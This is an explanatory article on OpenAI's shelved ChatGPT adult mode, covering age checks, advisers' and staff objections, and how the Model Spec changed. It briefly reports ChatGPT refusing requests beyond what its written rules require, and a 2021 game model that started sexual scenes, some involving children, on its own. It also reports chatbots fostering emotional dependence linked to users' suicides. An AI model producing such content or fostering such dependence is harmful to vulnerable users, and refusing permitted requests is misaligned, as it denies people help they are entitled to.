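# OpenAI's decision to halt ChatGPT's adult mode indefinitely (March 2026)

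## What OpenAI planned and how the plan was stopped

Adult mode was a planned setting in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, that would have let adults have erotic text conversations with it. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to release the feature that December. OpenAI then postponed it twice, and on 26 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

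ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. Axios reported in *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in March 2026, so any change in what it will write affects many people, including teenagers.

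The internet contains a lot of erotica, so a model trained on enough internet text can usually write it. ChatGPT declines because OpenAI gives it refusal training, in which developers reward the model for declining example requests and it learns to decline new, similar ones. A company can also run a classifier alongside the chatbot. This is a separate model that labels a message or a reply, for example as prohibited, so that the service can block it.

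Under these restrictions, ChatGPT will still discuss sex education, health and relationships, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) points out, but it may refuse requests for explicit material. Adult mode would have loosened that limit on explicit material for adults only.

### The announcement

OpenAI had been thinking about such a change for well over a year before Altman announced it. In May 2024 it published the first draft of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In a note in the draft, OpenAI raised the possibility of letting people make "NSFW content" where their age allowed it, if it could find a responsible way. It used the term, short for "not safe for work", to cover profanity, extreme gore and erotica. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that the company hoped to start a conversation about whether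 erotic text and nude images should always be off limits. She ruled out deepfakes, or fabricated images of real people. "This doesn't mean that we are trying now to create AI porn," she said in the interview, which Michigan Public (2024) carried.

Before OpenAI proposed loosening ChatGPT's restrictions, it had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution about users' mental health, as Altman later explained. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that their son had discussed methods with ChatGPT. That month Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram that he was proud of how little the company let short-term temptations distract it, and gave a "sex bot avatar" as an example of something it had not built. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, compared that remark with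 Altman's announcement two months later.

Altman announced the plan in a post on X on 14 October 2025. He wrote that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and less enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said OpenAI had now been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes the passage at length. Altman promised a version with more personality within weeks. At the end of the post, he wrote that in December, once OpenAI had extended its age checks, "we will allow even more, like erotica for verified adults". He tied this to the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", which the company repeated at every later stage.

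Only hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, an outside advisory group. It started with eight members, with backgrounds in psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. Their job, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. By June 2026 the same web page listed six members. The council could object to adult mode but had no power to stop it, because OpenAI gave it no vote on products: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Altman's post also surprised his own employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

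### The product as planned

Altman did not define "erotica", and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* noted that he left open how far it would go. The rest of the design emerged gradually over the next five months, partly from OpenAI and partly from its software.

The feature was to be opt-in. Altman wrote in a separate post that users would get no erotica unless they asked for it, as PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) reported. Text in the app's code later supported this. On 26 February 2026 the technology site Android Authority published the results of a teardown, a search of an app's installation file for traces of unreleased features. Version 1.2026.055 of ChatGPT's Android app contained the label "Naughty chats" and the explanation "This setting lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language, when you ask." So a user would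 have had to switch the setting on and then ask. Further text limited the setting to users of 18 and over and warned that some settings require age verification. The text is good evidence of what OpenAI was building in February, but poor evidence of how close it was to a launch. Android Authority's *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification* (2026) included the usual warning that features found this way may never reach the public.

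Adult mode was also to be text only at launch, with no erotic images, voice or video, even though ChatGPT can generate pictures and speak aloud, the Wall Street Journal reported in mid-March 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson described the product to the newspaper as smut and not pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. That description suggests something like racy fiction, but it doesn't establish how explicit a scene could become. The plan was narrower than the discussion Jang had opened in 2024, which also covered nude images.

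Some sexual material would have stayed banned for everyone. Altman wrote in October that OpenAI would still not allow content that harms others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently from other adults. He compared the arrangement to the age limits on R-rated films. The Journal reported that staff were working to stop the chatbot from writing scenes of non-consensual sex or child sexual abuse while allowing other erotica. OpenAI therefore had to lift only some of its restrictions on sexual content, which is harder than removing a filter entirely.

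All of this depended on knowing who was an adult, and for that OpenAI has two different tools. Age prediction is software that estimates from account data and behaviour whether a user is under 18, without asking for proof. Age verification is a check of proof, such as a live selfie or a government ID, and OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to carry it out. In ChatGPT the two work in sequence:

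1. Age prediction sorts the user into the adult or the under-18 group.
2. If the software cannot tell, the user goes into the under-18 group, with its stricter limits.
3. An adult who lands there by mistake can send a selfie to Persona and move to the adult group.

Altman had described this approach before the feature had a release date. He wrote that OpenAI would "play it safe" when in doubt and might ask for an ID in some cases or countries, which he called a privacy compromise for adults but a worthy one. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* quotes the passage.

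It remained unclear whether every user of adult mode would have to prove their age. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, which taken literally means adults who have shown proof. Yet under the sequence above, most adults never show any, because age prediction has already put them in the adult group. The February strings mention age verification but not who would have to go through it, and Android Authority could only guess that the setting would use both tools. If every user had to show proof, a teenager whom age prediction took for an adult would still face a second check. Without that requirement, the teenager could reach the erotica with no further check. Press reports have often failed to distinguish age prediction from age verification. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, for instance, attributes age prediction's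 error rate (about 12 percent of minors classed as adults) to an "age verification system".

OpenAI's spokespeople called the feature "adult mode" when speaking with reporters. It was labeled "Naughty chats" in the app and was reportedly known as "Citron mode" inside the company.

### Two postponements

OpenAI did not release adult mode in December 2025. On 11 December, the day the company announced its model GPT-5.2, Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, told reporters that the feature would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's 'Adult Mode' Is Coming in 2026* reported. She said OpenAI wanted to improve its age prediction first. The company was still testing in selected countries how well the system recognised teenagers and how often it mistook adults for them.

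The company began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. That month it also briefed the Expert Council on adult mode, and the members objected unanimously, according to the Wall Street Journal. The briefing and the objections were not yet public, and to an outsider in late February the feature would have looked close to release. Age prediction was running, the setting had a name and a description in the app, and a month of the promised quarter was left.

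In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again. Alex Heath broke the news in his newsletter, Sources, and a company spokesperson gave Axios the same explanation, that OpenAI was delaying adult mode to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now". That work was to make the chatbot more intelligent, personalised and proactive, and to improve its personality. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* includes the full statement. In it, the spokesperson reaffirmed the plan, saying "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults", but added that getting the experience right would take more time. OpenAI did not give a new date this time.

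Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026), dated 9 March, accepted the statement and concluded that the team did not seem to have hit any roadblocks. Later reporting makes that hard to believe. According to The Decoder's account of the Journal's article, internal concerns and technical problems contributed to the delay. People who spoke to the Financial Times said that colleagues had by then been debating whether to scrap the feature. The official reason may well have been true, but if these accounts are right, it was not the only one.

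The Journal's article appeared in mid-March, and the newspaper posted it on X on 16 March with the line that adult mode was "freaking out its own advisers". International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Advisers Alarmed as ChatGPT May Soon Let Users Have Erotic Conversations* reproduces the post. The article made public the council's January objections and the weakness of age prediction. OpenAI responded that the software met industry standards, that no such system would ever be completely foolproof, and that adult mode was still coming.

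### The halt

On Thursday 26 March, ten days after the Journal's post, Sriram reported for Reuters that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had shelved the erotic chatbot indefinitely. The Financial Times had a company statement and accounts from anonymous sources, which support different parts of the story. The table separates the two, following the versions in Business Today (2026), Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

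| Claim in the Financial Times report | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Adult mode is on hold, with no release date | OpenAI |
| Long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment comes before any product decision | OpenAI |
| There is not yet enough "empirical evidence" on those effects | OpenAI |
| Staff had debated scrapping the feature entirely | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
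| Some investors saw little to gain and a reputation to lose | Two unnamed people |
| Models trained to avoid erotica were hard to retrain, and illegal themes were hard to remove | Two unnamed people |
| A senior employee left partly because of the project | That former employee, unnamed |

Many headlines went further than the upper rows of this table. They said OpenAI had dropped, buried or abandoned adult mode, and some articles added that it did so because investors and staff had revolted. OpenAI confirmed a hold, and said it lacked evidence and wanted to concentrate on its core products. It had announced the closure of its video app, Sora, two days before. Engadget's opening sentence mixes confirmed and unconfirmed claims, so that OpenAI seems to have admitted giving way to employees and investors. Business Today separates them, and reports that the spokesperson confirmed only the hold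 and the research. When the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*.

We can therefore only infer that objections from inside and around the company decided the matter. The inference is reasonable because several people described the objections independently of the official statement, and it seems unlikely that new evidence about erotic chats turned up between 16 and 26 March. But readers cannot check these people's names or motives, and their accounts do not show which objection mattered most.

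On 26 March, OpenAI reopened the question of whether to release adult mode at all. When the feature lost its release date at the start of the month, the company had treated the launch as settled and only the timing as open. Now it said it would do research before making any "product decision". It was waiting for findings about how explicit chats and attachment to a chatbot affect people, and studies of that kind can take years, whereas in December it had been waiting for better age prediction, which its own engineers could improve and measure.

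Other outlets retold the Financial Times report within hours, with some discrepancies. The Next Web dated it to Wednesday. Reuters and AFP give Thursday 26 March, which is the date to use, though an article published overnight in London would still have reached American readers on Wednesday evening. The Next Web also put the closure of Sora on Monday of that week, but Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), published the day after the announcement, and Engadget both give Tuesday 24 March. The Next Web reported OpenAI's valuation as $300 billion, and The Decoder reported it as $730 billion. The higher figure is much more likely, because OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment in February, and at a valuation of $300 billion the investors would have received more than a quarter of the company.

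### Since March 2026

OpenAI has continued to develop the age checks that adult mode needed, but it has used them to restrict teenagers rather than loosen restrictions on adults. In August 2026 it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version that automatically applies to every user its age prediction identifies as under 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings.

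The rules on erotica for adults have not changed. A Crítica, a newspaper in the Brazilian city of Manaus, found no launch date or cancellation for the feature when it reviewed the matter on 6 September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for explicit content. The article is an explainer without new reporting from inside OpenAI, so it is better evidence of how the chatbot behaved than of what the company intended. Altman had promised the feature for December 2025, but no revival or formal cancellation had come to light by early December 2026.

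## The case for letting adults have erotic chats

Altman defended adult mode mainly as a matter of freedom. His fullest defence was a post on 15 October 2025, a day after the announcement, which The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025) quotes at length. He wrote that the reaction to the word "erotica" had surprised him, and that he had meant it as "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". Some OpenAI staff, users and outside researchers wanted the feature for other reasons, and the company's written policy had been moving towards allowing such content since 2024.

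### Altman's reasons

Altman's principle, "treat adult users like adults", means that adults may decide for themselves what legal material they want, and that a company should not overrule them because it finds their choice distasteful. For teenagers, he proposed that OpenAI put safety ahead of privacy and freedom, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*. He also argued that freedom matters more as AI takes up a larger part of people's lives. If people come to do most of their writing with a chatbot, restrictions on the chatbot will in practice limit what they can write.

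"We are not the elected moral police of the world," Altman wrote in the same post. Voters elect the legislators who decide what adults may read, and nobody elected OpenAI to decide that. One could reply that a bookshop without an erotica shelf isn't policing anyone, since its customers can go elsewhere. OpenAI holds itself to a different standard in its Model Spec of 27 October 2025 because it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, so it imposes absolute rules only where it thinks them necessary. People accept that a bookshop chooses its stock, but they would object if a phone company chose what they could talk about. ChatGPT is somewhere between the two, because it has an enormous number of users but they can switch to another chatbot in minutes.

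OpenAI couldn't have avoided moral judgements altogether. Altman kept a ban on "things that cause harm to others" but, as The Daily Beast pointed out, didn't explain what would count, so someone at the company would have had to decide.

His comparison with R-rated films relied on an age limit that society already accepts. American cinemas admit under-17s to these films only with a parent or guardian, while adults can watch them freely. That is a good precedent for an age limit instead of a ban. It is less useful for deciding how explicit a chat may become, because the most explicit films are rated NC-17, which is stricter than R, or not rated at all.

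Altman's other argument was that restrictions meant for people in distress had made ChatGPT worse for everyone else. If OpenAI could now recognise those people, it could protect them and relax the rules for the rest. eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* reports that Altman credited new tools with reducing the risks, and his reasoning is sound if the tools work. He may have meant changes like the one in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October 2025, which describe training a version of GPT-5 to detect signs of distress more accurately and point people to crisis services. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly disputed that the company had dealt with the problem. Even a tool that detected every crisis would not show how erotic chats affect people who were well to begin with.

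There is better evidence that people missed the older, looser chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the old model, Nolan reports, and some users mourned a friendship or a romance with it. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica* that Altman promised the next version would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. But these users wanted a familiar personality back, not necessarily erotica.

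### What users and researchers added

Written erotica is generally legal for adults in the United States, and many people read it. Joanne Jang of OpenAI argued in 2024 that sexuality and nudity matter in some creative work. In an NPR interview published in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*, she suggested that ChatGPT should perhaps write a steamy story on request, as a form of creative expression. For example, a novelist writing a legal book for adults can get the chatbot's help drafting every chapter except the one with an explicit love scene.

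Some users were angry about this. On OpenAI's own forum, a thread titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* called on the company to stop "sterilizing" art and introduce an age-verified adult mode. An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, also argued that getting a model to write erotica within limits is a real problem in making AI follow instructions, and that a solution might be useful elsewhere.

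Sexual health is a weaker argument for adult mode, because OpenAI's rules already allowed questions about it in 2024. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI uses a blunt question about what happens during intercourse as an example and marks a refusal as the wrong response. If ChatGPT still refuses such questions, its training has made it refuse more than the written rules require, and OpenAI could correct that without allowing erotica.

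Renee DiResta, then a research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argued for harm reduction. She told NPR that the risks were serious, but "better them offering legal porn with safety in mind" than people getting it from open-source models without such protections. Anyone can download an open-source model, so its maker has little control over what it writes. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* described people role-playing sex with mainstream chatbots for years, whether or not the terms of use allowed it. In a September 2025 survey of 1,012 American adults, nearly one in three reported an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The practice is clearly not rare, but that figure is surprisingly high and comes from a counselling business, so it needs confirmation.

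Harm reduction works best if most users of adult mode would have looked for erotic chats anyway. If the setting had introduced millions of new people to them, the total harm could have risen even though each chat was safer. Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, was more doubtful than DiResta and told NPR that the harm might outweigh the benefit. She worried most about images and video. Text could also do damage, for example in a romance scam, but she thought it less direct and invasive. That view counts in favour of OpenAI's later decision to start with text only.

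### What the Model Spec allowed, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the Model Spec both include an example in which a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In May 2024, OpenAI recommended a flat refusal. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the rule at the time, which was that the assistant should not serve content unsuitable for a professional setting. By October 2025, OpenAI recommended writing a story with plenty of sexual tension and no explicit detail.

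OpenAI had loosened its wording in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to letting people create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". The new text included the line "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited", as quoted by Wilkins in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. "Prohibited" was OpenAI's label for material that it bans in every context. It classed erotica as sensitive content, a milder category that the model may produce in some contexts but not others, so the line did not mean that ChatGPT could already write erotica for any adult. Erotica on request was still only a plan, which The Decoder described at the time in *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*.

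The version of 27 October 2025, published thirteen days after Altman's announcement, still barred the assistant from generating erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. In a note beneath the rule, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to provide one while strictly prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

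The exception for artistic contexts helps explain the forum thread's complaint. A novelist could reasonably take it as permission for an explicit scene, but the train example shows that OpenAI did not mean a bare request for a story to qualify. Another rule lets writers use ChatGPT to translate an explicit passage or correct its grammar, if they supply the text and the model adds no new explicit material.

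OpenAI also gave each rule a level of authority. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a "root" rule within a conversation. OpenAI can change a "system" rule by sending the model an instruction along with the conversation, but users and outside developers cannot. OpenAI said it had system rules partly because some limits should vary with a user's age. It separated the two levels in September 2025, according to its release notes, and placed the restriction on erotica at the system level. By late October, OpenAI could therefore have lifted the restriction for adults and kept it for teenagers without rewriting the document.

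The next revisions dealt with teenagers. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that require the model to refuse sexualised role-play with them. In August 2026 it clarified what kinds of relationship are appropriate between a chatbot and a teenager.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is close to Altman's principle, but it doesn't permit erotica. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the levels of authority essentially unchanged and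 the document similar in practice. None of the comparison's sixteen headings concerns sexual content, so the restriction on erotica has very probably survived. OpenAI still endorses the general principle, and its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, promise to maximise users' control over how they use its tools.

### The "sex bot avatar" remark

Altman's remark to Cleo Abram in August 2025 left him open to a charge of inconsistency. She had asked him for an example of a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race. He said OpenAI could do many things to "juice growth" that would be badly misaligned with its long-term goal. When she pressed him for an example, he paused for five seconds, then said OpenAI had not put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT. She said such an avatar would probably increase the time people spent in ChatGPT, and he agreed.

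404 Media compared this exchange with the October announcement and called the new plan a cash grab. Altman, who in August had treated a sexual product as a temptation to resist, was now presenting one as a way of respecting adults. OpenAI did not immediately comment when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked. The closest it came to a reply was telling Nolan that the announcement built on the latest Model Spec, which would mean OpenAI had been working towards erotica for adults since 2024 and had not reversed itself.

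The two positions are partly compatible. An avatar is an animated character that a company can design to flirt and keep people talking. Adult mode was to produce text, and only for adults who switched it on and asked. Someone could oppose the avatar and still think an adult should be able to request an erotic story. But Altman's concern in August was about products that increase the time people spend in ChatGPT, and erotic text could do that too. Along with the erotica, he had promised a chatbot that would act like a friend and seem very human if the user wanted. Combining that with explicit text would have brought ChatGPT much closer to the avatar he was proud of not building.

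### Mark Cuban's objection

Mark Cuban, an investor and television personality, told Altman on X that the plan would "backfire. Hard." He predicted that no parent would trust OpenAI's age checks and that parents would move their children to other chatbots. So OpenAI could lose families even if the checks worked, and Cuban could not see why it would take that risk. Roytburg added that school districts might also block ChatGPT.

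Cuban insisted that his complaint was "not about porn". He feared that children would form relationships with a chatbot that could take them in very personal directions without their parents' knowledge. That objection barely challenges the principle that adults should be allowed to have erotic chats. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group against pornography, rejected the principle itself, arguing that nobody, including adults, should have erotic role-play with a chatbot. Cuban's one worry about adults was that he wasn't sure such chats were psychologically safe for young adults. He wrote that "We just don't know yet how addictive LLMs [large language models] can be".

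In his post of 15 October, Altman answered the critics by pointing to the stricter treatment of teenagers, and OpenAI pointed Nolan to its age checks. These measures would keep children out if the software is good enough, but they don't address parents' distrust. Because OpenAI never launched the feature, nobody knows how many parents would have left.

### From reading to conversation

Altman's comparison with films depends on treating an erotic chat as something an adult consumes. A ratings board can watch a film before its release, and every viewer gets the same film. ChatGPT writes each scene during the conversation, for one person, and can draw on what that person has told it before, so no one can rate the scene in advance.

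Interaction by itself is no reason to take the choice away, since adults may also send each other sexual messages, ring a sex line or play an adult video game. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a more useful distinction between AI erotica and AI romance in a post that 404 Media quotes. She thought people were wrong to conflate the two, and she was more worried about romance, mostly because it could leave users vulnerable to the company behind the chatbot. The protests over GPT-4o illustrate her point, since some users thought of the model as a partner and OpenAI could replace it.

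It may be hard to offer erotic chats without encouraging emotional reliance. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that erotic content belongs with other forms of emotional engagement with a model. OpenAI's rules separate the two, at least on paper. In October 2025 it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This was a root rule, whereas the restriction on erotica was a system rule. OpenAI could therefore have allowed explicit writing for adults, but no adult setting could have removed the protection against reliance. A single story about strangers on a train would easily satisfy both rules, but a nightly role-play with the same attentive partner, who remembers the user's day, might not.

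Altman's argument is strongest for erotic stories and weakest for a chatbot that acts as a partner, where an adult would be accepting a risk that nobody had measured. Jenny Kim, a lawyer at Boies Schiller Flexner, accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs" in a BBC interview that Nolan cites. A defender of adult mode could answer that society didn't require long-term studies before letting adults read novels or play video games. Altman took that side in October 2025, leaving critics to justify a restriction. OpenAI shifted the burden to those who wanted the restriction lifted when it put the feature on hold in March 2026 for lack of evidence.

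## What OpenAI's advisers and staff objected to

The known objections from OpenAI's advisers and staff were about the effects of having ChatGPT write erotica, not about adults reading it. The objectors feared that some users would develop emotional dependence, meaning a reliance on the chatbot for support or affection that harms their well-being, relationships or daily life. They also expected teenagers to get access. Most of them spoke privately, and the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times reported their views. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's product safety team, objected under his own name.

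### The members of the Expert Council

OpenAI assembled the Expert Council over several months in 2025, first consulting many of the future members informally, for example on parental controls. In September, a month before naming them, OpenAI wrote that the council would advise on products, research and policy while the company remained "accountable for the choices we make". The members first met OpenAI's teams in person about a week before OpenAI announced the council on 14 October. The table draws on OpenAI's own descriptions and on Belanger (2025), *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*.

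| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| David Bickham | Studies social media and young people's mental health at Boston Children's Hospital |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Studies how AI affects children's development at the nonprofit everyone.AI |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Computer scientist at Georgia Tech who studies online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Psychologist at Hunter College who designs digital games for mental health |
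| Sara Johansen | Founder of Stanford University's Digital Mental Health Clinic |
| David Mohr | Studies technology for treating depression and anxiety at Northwestern University |
| Andrew Przybylski | Professor of human behaviour and technology |
| Robert Ross | Former paediatrician who ran The California Endowment, a health foundation |

The council's members had disagreed about chatbots before they joined. De Choudhury told the New York Times in April 2025 that for people without human company, a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all". Johansen saw great potential for AI in mental health support, and Przybylski had co-written a 2023 study disputing the idea that internet access had broadly harmed mental health. Mohr doubted that an AI would soon be able to act as a therapist. Dennis-Tiwary had written that using such unreliable technology among children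 and other vulnerable people was "of immense ethical concern". Belanger collected these remarks on the day OpenAI named the council. They suggest that the company had not chosen a panel of opponents, which makes the members' later agreement about adult mode more significant.

The council had no specialist in suicide prevention, although Belanger reported that dozens of experts in the field had urged OpenAI a month earlier to consult people who knew it deeply. The company was also facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. De Choudhury's work was the closest to suicide prevention. In a 2023 study, partly funded by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, she reported that chatbots offering therapy recognised suicidal behaviour only about half the time.

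OpenAI also got clinical advice from its separate Global Physician Network. Some of the network's clinicians, including specialists in psychiatry and crisis intervention, tested how ChatGPT answered people in distress. This partly answers the criticism, but in the Journal's account of adult mode, OpenAI briefed the council, and none of the council's eight members specialised in the danger that one of them soon described.

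### The January meeting

When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, it had already missed its December launch date and was aiming for the end of March. It had also told the members that it meant to go ahead despite their concerns, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report.

All the members opposed it. Their main warnings were that AI-written erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would inevitably find ways around the protections. Even if age prediction made no mistakes, a determined teenager could borrow a parent's account.

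One member, referring to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The phrase appears to echo the lawsuit, which had accused ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach". Press summaries don't name the people who died, but a case Adler described in October 2025 fits. A 35-year-old man who had called one ChatGPT persona his "beloved" died by suicide after OpenAI removed it. Some articles also mention a 14-year-old who died after a romantic relationship with a chatbot from a different company, Character.AI, so his death cannot be one of the ChatGPT cases, though it may illustrate the same danger.

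The remark was probably less absolute than most headlines suggested. Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*, which excerpts Ars Technica, reports that the member saw this risk "without major updates to ChatGPT" and was thinking of vulnerable users prone to such bonds. The Decoder and Engadget both omit the condition about updates. On that reading, OpenAI could have met the objection by changing the product first.

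These deaths are evidence that some people became dangerously attached to a chatbot that normally refused to write erotica. They don't show how much erotica would have added to that attachment. The council's warning also assumed that sexual intimacy would deepen it, which is plausible, but OpenAI had no data from a launched product to test this.

The council's members all objected to adult mode, but The Decoder's statement that they "voted unanimously" against it is most likely a journalist's shorthand. That phrase appears in the article's introduction, while the body says only that the members "unanimously pushed back". Engadget describes them as unanimous in warning the company. Neither outlet mentions a motion, a ballot or a count, and OpenAI's description of the council includes no voting procedure.

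Da Costa reports in *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* that the members were angry and that their rebuke surprised executives. The anger is believable, since OpenAI had recruited them to advise on well-being and then told them it would go ahead anyway. The surprise is less so, because the company already knew of their concerns, according to The Decoder. Da Costa also dates the March postponement to February, so the article is a weak basis for details that other accounts lack.

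OpenAI did not dispute the council's opposition when the Journal's article appeared in March. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that a spokeswoman said ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. That was the company's most direct answer to the warning about dependence. Such encouragement might help someone who uses the chatbot a little too much, but it seems less likely to help a person who already thinks of the chatbot as a partner, because the advice to look elsewhere would come from that partner, perhaps in the middle of a scene the user had asked for. Two months after the meeting, and despite the council's objections, OpenAI still hoped to launch in about a month, according to the Journal's article as cited by Tangermann.

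By June 2026 Johansen and Przybylski were no longer on OpenAI's list of members. The company gave no reason on the page, and nothing connects their absence with adult mode. Cerioli, who had objected in January, was still listed. On 5 October 2026 she spoke on a panel at an OpenAI event in Washington about AI and teenagers (Langreo, 2026, *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*).

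### What the staff feared

According to The Decoder, employees had also raised the risks of compulsive use, a tendency towards increasingly extreme content, and the displacement of real social and romantic relationships.

A person can use a chatbot compulsively without being emotionally dependent on it. Unlike a novel or a film, an erotic chat continues for as long as the user keeps typing, and each reply is written for that user.

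The drift towards extreme content could come from the user or the model. Users may tire of one kind of scene and ask for something stronger. The model may also take the story further without being asked, because more of the same is a likely continuation of a scene that is already sexual or violent. Rules about what users may request don't prevent the model from adding such content unprompted.

Displacement is the hardest of these risks to judge because it depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Someone who stops seeing friends to spend evenings with a chatbot loses time with them, but the people De Choudhury mentioned, who lack human company, may have little to lose. Even then, the chatbot could reduce their motivation to look for company.

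Altman had touched on this problem in his October 2025 reply to critics, when he said OpenAI would let users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic" (Fortune, 2025). These aims can conflict if, for example, a user wants to find a partner this year but also wants another erotic scene tonight. Altman did not explain which of these ChatGPT should prioritize.

Some staff also questioned whether an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity, according to Business Today's account of the Financial Times report. A former senior employee told the Financial Times, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections." Business Today says the issue contributed to this person's departure, while Engadget says the employee left over it. Business Today's wording is safer, since people rarely leave a senior job for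 a single reason.

The former employee's complaint also applies to the friendlier ChatGPT that Altman had promised alongside erotica, which could replace someone's friends without writing anything explicit. Halting adult mode therefore addressed only part of the complaint.

OpenAI put the feature on hold for lack of evidence, which came close to accepting the staff's concern without conceding that they were right.

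### Steven Adler and the events of 2021

OpenAI had already had problems with sexual role-play on its models, Adler wrote in a New York Times op-ed in late October 2025, which DT Next reprinted in edited form as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that in the spring of 2021 the product safety team discovered that a prominent customer's role-playing game was producing many sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Users started some of these scenes and the AI started others. One analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd".

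The game was almost certainly AI Dungeon, made by the Utah startup Latitude. A player typed what a character did or said, and the model wrote the next part of the adventure. Latitude launched it in December 2019, and OpenAI gave the startup early access to a more powerful model the following summer, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*.

OpenAI responded by banning content depicting the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude agreed with the rule but not with the timetable. The company recalls in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. It built its own, fearing that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down. The filter blocked so many harmless stories that even players who accepted the rule struggled to write.

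After months of debate about user freedom, OpenAI banned all erotic uses of its models. Da Costa dates the ban to late 2021, which is consistent with OpenAI adopting a narrow rule about children that spring and a general one later in the year.

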